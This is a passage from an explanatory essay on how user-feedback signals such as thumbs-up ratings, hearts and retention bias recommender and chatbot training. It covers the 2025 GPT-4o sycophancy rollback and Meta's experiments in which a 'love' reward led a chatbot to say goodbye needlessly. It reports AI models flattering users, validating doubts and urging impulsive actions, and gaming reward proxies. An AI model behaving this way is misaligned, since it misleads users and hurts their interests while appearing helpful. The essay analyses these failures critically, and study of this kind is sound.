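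The researchers tried this on 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommender, using three metrics that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. On held-out tests, the combination had a quality of 0.30. The best single metric reached 0.26, an older method of combining the metrics reached 0.28, and one of the experts' metrics reached 0.03.

Sometimes a company can measure its "north star", the long-term metric it ultimately wants to improve, in the same experiment as a proxy, but too imprecisely to rely on it alone. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) derives the best weighted average of the two metrics. In the Netflix program that Chou studied, the north star was plays and the proxy was clicks. The best weights depend on how many people are in each group.

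| People per group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Relying on a proxy alone becomes riskier as experiments grow. Suppose a change increases clicks but not plays. A larger experiment makes the rise in clicks more certain, so a team that looks only at clicks is more likely to launch a useless change. In Chou's simulations, the rate of these false positives rose with sample size unless the proxy tracked the north star perfectly, but it fell with sample size when the blend was used.

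Plays are still a form of engagement. Chou notes that most product changes affect retention so little that only a very large experiment can detect the effect.

### The faults of retention

Suppose half of all users return and a change raises that share to 50.05%. An experiment would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance threshold. Adjusting for users' earlier behavior can reduce this number, but few companies have enough users to test many changes this way.

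Retention is also slow to measure. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023) reports that product teams usually run an experiment for one or two weeks before deciding on a launch. Cunningham and colleagues give two examples of effects that later reversed. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of ads, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising. In both cases, a two-week test like those at ShareChat and Twitch would have shown an effect in the wrong direction.

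Nor can a company observe which item brought a user back, since a person may see hundreds of posts before deciding whether to return.

A test on current users also leaves out people who never joined or who left before the experiment began. If a feed full of arguments puts off newcomers, a test on those who stayed may show no harm.

Finally, a return visit looks the same whether a person benefits from the platform or comes back out of habit or dependence. Facebook's MSI ranking mostly increased daily use, but a 2018 company survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Ranking changes rarely have a measurable effect on well-being, so this is weak evidence that the extra visits did people no good, but it shows that daily use can rise without any sign that people are better off.

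Weights chosen to predict retention carry over its faults, as do surveys chosen for their correlation with it. In the earlier example, thumbs-up ratings have a flattery bias of 2, a survey has a bias of −1 and return visits have a bias of 1. Suppose value, flattery and the noise in each signal are independent and each have a variance of 1. The table shows two sets of weights on thumbs-up ratings and the survey, one that best predicts return visits and one that best predicts value. Each set is scaled to sum to 1.

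| Weights chosen to predict | Thumbs-up | Survey | Flattery bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Value | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Choosing the weights by long-term retention makes the score more biased toward flattery than return visits are. The survey could remove nearly all of that bias, but it gets little weight because its answers don't correlate with return visits.

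## The GPT-4o update: user signals that agreed and were wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. Those users preferred its responses and came back more often, so approval and retention both favored the update. OpenAI released it to everyone and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

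### From training to rollback

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one model. The changes in the April update involved user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the age of the data, among other things. The feedback change added a reward to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

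*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and chose the few with the best intelligence and safety scores to test with users. Four employees said users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

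The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and objected that it pushed too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had written guidelines instructing the model to avoid sycophancy, but its launch process didn't test for it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI chose the good metrics over the impressions of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

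The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached all users the next day. People soon complained that the model was flattering them. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

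The previous version, GG, was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not revert to a version before GG because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

### Training on head-to-head choices

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) later reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that a shift toward user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reproduces the longer text of their article. Another user signal came from showing ChatGPT users two responses to the same request, millions of times a day, and asking which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation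 of these choices, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

Early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. One person who worked on GPT-4o said the method gave daily use "a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

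Users may have preferred the model for clearer writing or a friendlier tone, which can be real improvements, so higher preference without higher ability does not prove that it had learned to flatter. But the method, like thumbs-up ratings, makes flattery hard to penalize because the person who judges the response is also the person it flatters. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and judges the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good has a stake in the answer that an outside rater lacks.

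### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models. The second called them an additional reward introduced in this update. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly, for example to select training examples, but neither explanation mentions this.

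In its later explanation, OpenAI also named more causes. It believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It added that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. In the employees' simpler account in the Times, teams examined HH's training and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI did not mention training on head-to-head choices in either of its explanations.

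The accounts also conflict over the warnings. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had found the model slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, staff had identified the sycophancy before the launch but had no measurement of it to weigh against the favorable metrics.

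OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It gave no weights for the reward signals and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed. OpenAI's statement that the primary reward lost influence is therefore the best evidence of the mechanism, but outsiders cannot check it.

### How a small reward can tip the balance

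The mechanism is plausible even if the new reward was small. In the notation of the first section, suppose the primary reward has a bias of −0.4 toward flattery, so it mildly discourages it, and the thumbs reward has a bias of 2. If the weights sum to 1 and the thumbs reward has a weight of w, the bias of the combined reward is

−0.4(1 − w) + 2w = −0.4 + 2.4w

The bias is zero at w = 1/6, where the thumbs reward has a fifth of the primary reward's weight, and any larger w makes training favor flattery. The threshold ratio is the same whether developers reduce the primary reward's weight or add the thumbs reward on top.

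A thumbs reward with a weight of 1/12 would raise the bias from −0.4 to −0.2, so the total would still discourage flattery. Suppose two other changes in the same update, such as those to memory and data, each push the model toward flattery as much as another 0.2 of bias would. The table shows how training changes the odds of a flattering response over an equally valuable plain one, using the formula for ideal training from the first section with λ = 0.25.

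| Changes included | Bias | Odds after training, as a multiple of the odds before |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | 0.20 |
| Any one | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Any two | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0.2 | 2.2 |

With only one of the changes, the trained model flatters less than it did before reinforcement learning, but with all three it flatters more. The effects of the changes add up, so no special interaction between them is needed to produce this result. A test for sycophancy would have revealed the problem early, because each change alone more than doubles the odds of flattery compared with the old training. The same shift could have looked like an improvement in a test of whether users liked the model.

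A reward's nominal weight can also understate its influence, which depends on how much its scores vary between replies. Many casual messages have no correct answer, so a reward for correctness may score every reply about the same. Suppose the primary reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 10%, and two replies differ by 0.1 on the primary reward and by 1 in the opposite direction on the thumbs reward. The weighted difference is 0.09 on the primary reward and 0.10 on the thumbs reward, so the reply with the better thumbs score gets the higher total.

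Lambert goes further and argues that reinforcement learning will always increase whichever reward is easiest to increase. "Always" is too strong, because the outcome depends on each reward's weight and on how the rewards conflict. Lambert also infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model was easy to over-optimize. OpenAI confirmed that it used a reward based on thumbs ratings, but not how that reward worked.

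### A launch test with the same bias as the training

The A/B test was supposed to catch such mistakes. In its A/B tests, OpenAI tracked thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. But the new reward was also based on thumbs ratings, and if Schechner and colleagues are right, side-by-side data was used in GPT-4o's training more generally. A good result on these metrics therefore showed that training had raised what it was meant to raise, but gave little independent evidence that users were better off.

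Return visits can share the bias, even though they look more independent because no account describes OpenAI using them as a reward. Suppose a new model's responses are worth 0.5 less to users and contain one more unit of flattery. With the biases assumed in the first section, the average result on each measure changes as follows.

| Measure | Bias toward flattery | Change with the new model |
|---|---|---|
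| Thumbs-up ratings | 2 | +1.5 |
| Return visits | 1 | +0.5 |
| Survey a week later | −1 | −1.5 |

Both measures available at launch improve, although the model has become worse. Testing it on more people would make OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The measures' agreement is also weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. If each favored a worse model 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would do so 1% of the time, but if flattery caused both errors, they could coincide nearly 10% of the time.

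Only OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem with the model's manner. The company's other tests covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and safety, and results on the behavior tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

Choosing between model versions by A/B test is itself a form of optimization. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that if a company keeps only the updates that raise retention, the model will drift toward whatever raises it, even if retention isn't part of any reward. The essay describes this pressure as weak so far, because each test gives only one yes-or-no decision. But when OpenAI chose HH, it was selecting among several versions that training had already pushed toward user approval, so the selection added to an existing bias.

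### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and it planned to give interactive testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates before launch. In an August interview summarized in *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025), Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI now measured sycophancy with every model release.

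OpenAI also changed the rewards for GPT-5, which became the default model in August. It scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This is more direct than reducing the weight of thumbs ratings, because it can offset their bias toward flattery while keeping the useful information in a thumbs-down. The hostility penalty in the Twitter audit worked similarly.

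On a fixed set of conversations that could provoke sycophancy, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In preliminary A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. If OpenAI used similar grading for the reward and for these measurements, both could miss the same subtle flattery.

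Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, Turley told Heath that overall use was growing and that the data might not adequately show how the heaviest users felt. He called people's attachment to the chatbot a "side effect" and said that decisions driven by near-term metrics usually ruin a product.

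The pressure to increase use returned in the autumn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Turley told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarizes a report by The Information that engagement metrics were also taking precedence in the later stages of training. But in May, Lambert had written that people who train model behavior at the leading companies were not thinking about retention at all. Priorities may have changed after May, or the two sources may have spoken to different people.

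In December 2025, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and gave a top position on LM Arena as an example of the goal. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of these signals. The company told them it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety testing. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives these signals, so the size of the adjustment is unknown.

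In a March 2026 interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), the host asked Turley to divide 100 points among measures of success such as revenue, engagement and retention. Turley put them all on long-term retention, meaning whether people come back after three months, but said no single measure was enough to optimize for. He also said recent model updates had "methodically" addressed user feedback, which could mean fixing common complaints, training on ratings or both.

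### Would long-term satisfaction have caught it?

In its first explanation of the failure, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this would have stopped HH depends on how the company measures satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, and it also treated users returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

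Daily return would have failed as a safeguard, because it had favored HH in the A/B test. A three-month measure might have done better. When Facebook removed its quality measures, activity rose at first but was lower after two years, and users could tire of flattery in the same way. HH was fully released for only about three days, so nobody knows what would have happened.

GPT-4o's history gives some reason for doubt. Daily use rose after OpenAI trained the model on user signals, and more than a year after its launch, people were still attached enough to demand it back. They had many reasons to return, including its usefulness, so this doesn't show that flattery retained them. A later section covers experiments on flattery and return intentions, which address that question more directly.

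Asking users whether they were satisfied could fail for the same reason. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, one user told Altman that strong bonds with the old model should count as "a measure of success". But a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their difficulties may have led them to use it heavily, rather than the reverse, but either way, returning often was a poor sign that someone was doing well.

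Averages also hide rare harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If these users were otherwise typical and all stopped using ChatGPT, total use would fall by only 0.07%. In practice, some would use it more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and described people who returned every day for hours.

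A survey about how the advice turned out, like the one in the first section's example, would be more useful. But the answers might take months to arrive, too late for OpenAI's launch decision, and many people would never answer or would blame bad results on something other than the chatbot.

Asking the model about ideas already known to be bad is a quicker check before a launch. The user who proposed the soggy cereal cafe tested the model this way publicly. Someone who believed in the cafe might have given the same reply a thumbs-up and come back the next day for help with the menu.

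## Meta AI: a reward for "love" reactions added to helpfulness and safety

Meta published the reward weights from an experiment on its chatbot, Meta AI, whereas OpenAI never published how much weight it gave users' ratings of GPT-4o in a similar effort. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a language model and tested them on real users. The versions differed only in the weight of one reward, which predicted whether users would react with a heart, or "love". As the weight rose, the model received more hearts, but it also said goodbye more often for no good reason.

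### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a response and choose an emoji. They give a heart to about one message in a thousand, which still provides enough data because Meta AI has so many users. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They write that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes" and that the checks come later.

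To check the link with satisfaction, they compared signals from a user's first day with retention, which they defined as being active 8 to 14 days later. Their regression controlled for differences such as how many prompts users sent and how often they generated images on the first day. The table shows how the odds of retention changed when a signal was 10 percentage points higher.

| First-day signal | Odds multiplied by |
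|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

The odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. If 20% of users stay, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying the odds by 1.08 gives 0.27, which means 21.3% stay.

Hearts had the strongest positive link, which is one reason the researchers preferred them to thumbs-up. The researchers reported no confidence intervals, though, so the gap between 1.08 and 1.05 may be noise. Thumbs-down had a negative link of about the same strength (1/0.93 is also about 1.08), but they didn't use it as a penalty.

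As with likes at Spotify, people who already enjoy the product more may be more likely both to give hearts and to stay. Controlling for first-day activity removes only part of that difference in enjoyment, so these figures do not show that hearts, or the responses that receive them, make people stay.

The strongest version in the experiment raised the share of responses with "love" reactions by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the link between these reactions and retention were entirely causal, that would increase the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no retention results from their live test.

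### Training a model to predict hearts

The training data consisted of one million responses from real conversations, each with up to ten turns of history. About 100,000 of the responses had received a heart. The researchers made hearts much more common than in ordinary use because a model trained on the natural mix could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart.

Meta trained a small version of its language model, Llama 3, to predict the probability that a user would react to a response with a heart. It then tested the model on 5,000 later conversations. Given one response with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time.

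Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same request, so a difference in rating must come from the responses. Each "love" reaction comes from a separate conversation, so it may reflect the user's mood or an earlier answer rather than the response itself. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired responses, discarded one of each pair at random and labeled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two responses to the same request, and the gap shrank with more data.

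But this test left out the main difficulty, which is that the situation on Meta AI strongly predicts whether a user will leave a heart. Hearts are concentrated in certain conversations, such as those about personal writing or bonding with the AI, and users often leave them at the end. In the test, the researchers discarded responses at random, so every request was equally likely to have a good or a bad label, and the request itself didn't help predict which.

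### Three rewards on three sets of prompts

The training combined the love reward with a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, both based on data from expert annotators. Each reward scored only the responses to its own set of prompts.

| Reward | Prompts it scored | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Instructions and reasoning tasks from annotators and users | 0.7 |
| Safety | Attempts to draw out harmful content | 0.3 |
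| Love | Requests from real users | 0, 0.1 or 0.3 |

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The Perfect Blend*. They argue against applying the same weighted sum of rewards to every prompt, because a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit safe requests but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. They instead give each kind of prompt its own reward, along with "judges" that catch known flaws, such as a wrong answer to a math problem.

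For each prompt, the language model wrote four responses, and the researchers chose the one that scored highest on the reward for that prompt set. They then trained the model to make the chosen response more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The weights in Xu and colleagues' method determine how strongly the updates from each prompt set count, unlike the weights in a recommender's value model, which combine several scores for a single item.

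Xu and colleagues had also trained a model on predicted user approval, but they measured the gain with the same predictor that had supplied the training data. Han and colleagues went further and ran an A/B test of their models, with at least a million prompts per version.

### More hearts, less helpful answers

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
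| 95% confidence interval | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 and 1,280. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many. This matters most for the smaller gain, whose interval barely excludes zero.

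Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower love weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have an arbitrary zero point, so only the differences between them are meaningful. In the standard model behind these scores, annotators prefer the higher-scoring of two responses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in score. The drop of 0.07 at the lower weight corresponds to annotators preferring the original model's response about 52% of the time, and the drop of 0.25 at the higher weight to about 56%.

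The version that gained 28% in hearts did not maintain helpfulness, although the paper's introduction describes a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Han and colleagues favor the version with a weight of 0.1 as the better balance.

Responses changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. "Love" reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The reward model did poorly at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, so the researchers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

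### How the farewell habit arose

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, when they have what they need and are about to go. The last response is usually a farewell, so it gets the credit for the whole conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* offers a way to describe the problem. The 2026 paper treats feedback as the joint result of two things, whether the user liked the response and whether the user took the trouble to react:

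P(heart) = P(user likes it) × P(user reacts, given that they like it)

Suppose 80% of users like a useful answer and one in 800 of those users gives it a heart, while 50% like a farewell and one in 250 of those gives it a heart. The useful answer gets a heart 0.1% of the time and the farewell 0.2%. A reward model that predicts hearts perfectly will give the farewell twice the score, although fewer people like it. Meta's training data also counted every response without a heart as a negative example, including those that users liked but didn't react to.

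Training on love reactions led the chatbot to say goodbye when the conversation wasn't ending. In one example, a user greeted it partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model with the higher love weight said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on love reactions also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question, such as an offer of further help.

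Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, because only that version said goodbye repeatedly. But the greeting example came from the version with a weight of 0.1, which said "bye" almost three times as often as the original model. Compared with the higher weight, the lower weight reduced the gain in hearts by about two thirds but the increase in "bye" by less than 40%.

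Farewells can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. If each extra response containing "bye" were twice as likely as usual to get a heart, the extra farewells at the higher weight would increase hearts by about 2%, compared with the measured 28%. Goodbyes without the word "bye" may also have contributed, but most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

### Which side effects the other rewards could offset

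The researchers knew in advance that the love reward gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. They tried filtering these examples out of the training data, but this helped little, so they left them in and relied on the safety reward to offset the bias.

This mostly worked. The safety reward favors refusals on the prompts where refusing is right. Violations rose by 1.4 percentage points with a love weight of 0.1, but did not rise further when the weight was tripled.

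They also checked for a bias toward long answers. The love reward's scores correlated with length at only 0.10, and average response length changed by no more than 2% during training.

No reward offset the bias toward farewells. The helpfulness reward might have penalized a needless goodbye, but it scored only replies to its own prompts, not those used for the love reward. Its prompts were mostly instructions and reasoning tasks, where the model has little reason to say goodbye. The following invented scores for three replies to a user who has just typed "ok" show the difference.

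| Reply | Helpfulness | Love |
|---|---|---|
| Farewell | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Warm, relevant reply | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Plain, relevant reply | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If only the love reward scores these replies, the farewell scores highest, whatever weight the love reward has. A smaller weight only makes the model learn the habit more slowly. If both rewards score every reply, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for love, the totals are 0.41, 0.67 and 0.62, so the warm, relevant reply scores highest. The farewell would score highest only if the weight on love exceeded about 1.17.

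Separate prompt sets are still useful. Han and colleagues found it important to use each reward on the kind of prompt it was trained for, and a reward that cannot detect false statements should not be used to rank answers to factual questions. But unlike the signals in the first section's examples, rewards that score different responses can offset each other's errors only if what the model learns from one set of prompts carries over to another.

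Adding a second user signal, whether the user continues the conversation, might have helped. That signal is probably biased against farewells, so it could offset the bias of love reactions toward them. But it could also reward responses that keep people talking for no good reason, which was one of the complaints about OpenAI's HH, and both signals may share a bias toward flattery. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later paper on Meta's character chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found the same end-of-conversation bias in thumbs-up reactions and judged models of user signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

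### Why a correlation of 0.95 gave no protection

Han and colleagues also tested the love reward model on ten versions of Meta's chat model that had not been trained directly on hearts. For each version, they compared the average predicted probability of a heart on the same 10,000 prompts with the actual change in hearts in an A/B test, and found a correlation of 0.95. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside separate checks on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety.

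That correlation measures how accurately the model predicts hearts, so it can't show whether hearts are a good measure of value. The predictions stayed reasonably accurate even for the two versions trained on them. The average predicted probability of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, both within the confidence intervals for the actual gains of 9.7% and 28%. Anyone choosing which version to release by predicted hearts alone would therefore have picked the one that said goodbye most often.

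Even a correlation of 0.95 with value itself would not have been enough. Suppose a model's average score is V + F, where V is the value of its responses apart from farewells and F is the amount of needless farewells. Suppose its real benefit to users is V − F. If V and F vary independently across the ten models, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.16, the correlation between score and benefit is

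(1 − 0.16²) / (1 + 0.16²) = 0.95

The correlation is high because the ten models hardly differ in F. Such small differences are plausible for models that nobody had trained to earn "love" reactions. Training on the score can then increase F far beyond the range found in these models. If F rises by 1 and V stays the same, the score rises by 1 and the benefit falls by 1.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this problem part of its definition of reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward in the behavior of an original system, but optimizing the proxy produces a system with a lower true reward than the original. In one example, a traffic simulator, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but the relationship stops holding when self-driving cars learn to maximize average speed.

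It is unclear whether Meta's model meets this stricter definition. Users gave it more "love" reactions and it did worse by annotators' standards, but nobody measured whether people were worse off overall.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the stronger the correlation, the less developers need to restrict how far training moves a model from the original. Using Meta's 0.95 in that calculation would be a mistake, because the theorem concerns the correlation between the proxy and the true reward for individual actions, whereas Meta compared each model's average predicted and actual hearts. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual responses, so it can produce a much higher correlation.

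### Making helpfulness a condition

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted love reactions only when a response also has a high helpfulness score, a form of constrained optimization. In the example above, a minimum helpfulness of 0.5 would exclude the farewell, and the warm reply would then be chosen over the plain one for its higher love score. The minimum prevents a high love score from making up for an unhelpful response, which can happen with a weighted sum. The researchers expect a goodbye to meet the helpfulness minimum when the user is actually leaving.

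They did not test this proposal. A similar cutoff on predicted satisfaction worked better than plain multiplication in Google's video recommender, which gives some reason for optimism.

The fix would require the helpfulness reward to score ordinary conversation as well as instructions and reasoning tasks. It might work poorly in the worst cases, because the model repeated its goodbyes most often when the user's message was unclear. If someone types gibberish, every reply may get a low helpfulness score. No reply would then meet a strict minimum, and the farewell might meet a looser one. The condition would also do little to prevent flattery in an otherwise helpful answer, which could meet the minimum and still earn a higher "love" score.

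## Meta's character chatbots: user signals kept out of direct training

Meta also tried "love" reactions and other user signals on a second product, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, but decided against using these signals as a direct reward there. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the characters' language model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta tested the other eight on the public in week-long A/B tests.

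The stated goal was engagement, measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user took part, so it partly reflects return visits. Depth is the average number of messages per user, among those who sent at least one.

### Annotators' choices as the main reward

Breadth and depth can't be measured for a single response, so Meta needed a substitute that could score one. Trained annotators picked the more engaging of two responses, and Meta trained its main reward model, called the preference model, on their choices. Some of the conversations came from users, and others were internal chats by contractors, researchers and content specialists.

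In a supporting role, Meta trained mostly smaller models to predict five things a user might do after a response.

| Signal | What the user does | How Meta interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Sends another message within 10 minutes | The response was engaging |
| Love | Adds a "love" emoji | The response was good and moved the user |
| Thumbs-up | Adds a thumbs-up emoji | The response was helpful or accurate |
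| Thumbs-down | Adds a thumbs-down emoji | The response was poor or wrong |
| Written feedback | Comments on the response | The response needs improvement |

Nie and colleagues prioritized data from annotators because the user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They had more control over the annotators' data. For example, they dropped pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model would not learn to favor responses for being long or having many emojis.

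But annotators judged how engaging a response was, not whether it benefited the user, so the main reward was also a proxy for engagement. If Schulman is right about the source of sycophancy, the advantage of using annotators is that they often judge answers to someone else's messages.

Some of the noise may also come from how Meta used the signals. Its model for written feedback predicted only whether a user would comment and ignored what the comment said. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revised responses written with and without the user's feedback. The revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. Language model judges frequently missed the fix and chose the other revision, so developers who rely on such judges will underrate feedback.

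### Four biases in the user signals

Users often don't react when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these reactions scores long answers above clarifying questions, even if the question made the good answer possible.

Users tend to give thumbs-up reactions, like hearts, at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy, but politely saying good night is closer to Meta AI's needless farewells than to flattery.

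As on Meta AI, the share of positive reactions varies by type of use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict these reactions without judging the response. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 4% of responses in one type of use and 1% in another, and both types are equally common. A model that recognizes only the type will score a response with a thumbs-up above one without it 65% of the time, counting ties as half. But it can't help choose between two responses to the same message, because it gives both the same score.

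The models also gave too much weight to the user's earlier mood. If the user was already delighted, the models predicted a high chance of a thumbs-up whatever the chatbot wrote next.

Type of use and earlier mood are mostly the same for every response to a given message, so their effects largely cancel when a system compares those responses. Length and polite endings vary between responses, so the biases toward long answers and polite endings remain. Reinforcement learning could teach a chatbot to produce more of both, and to steer conversations toward whatever type of use earns the most thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues don't report the size of any of the four biases.

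### Selecting examples instead of rewarding responses

Because of these biases, Nie and colleagues used predicted user signals to select training examples instead of as a reward. They kept only two signals, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, whose prediction models had performed most consistently. Their method, rejection sampling, scores several responses to a user's message and uses the highest-scoring one as a training example if its score is high enough. The chatbot learns to imitate these examples before reinforcement learning begins.

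The paper is inconsistent about the role of user signals in training. Its methods section first describes a composite reward that combines the preference model with several user-signal models. Later in that section, and again in the discussion of results, user signals are described as serving only to select training examples. Meta may have changed its practice during development, since Nie and colleagues attribute the restriction partly to the failure of version 12. If so, user signals may have been part of the reward that produced that version, but Nie and colleagues don't say whether they were.

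Selection has a weaker effect than reinforcement learning. In the first section's bell-curve illustration, the most flattering of 16 responses is only about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. But the effect can build up over many versions if the selected responses train the model that writes the next batch.

Even one round of selecting replies by a user signal can have a side effect. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, write 20 replies to each message and kept the one with the highest predicted chance of a given user behavior. The second column below shows how much more often annotators preferred the selected reply than the original chatbot's.

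| Behavior used to select replies | Annotators' preference | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
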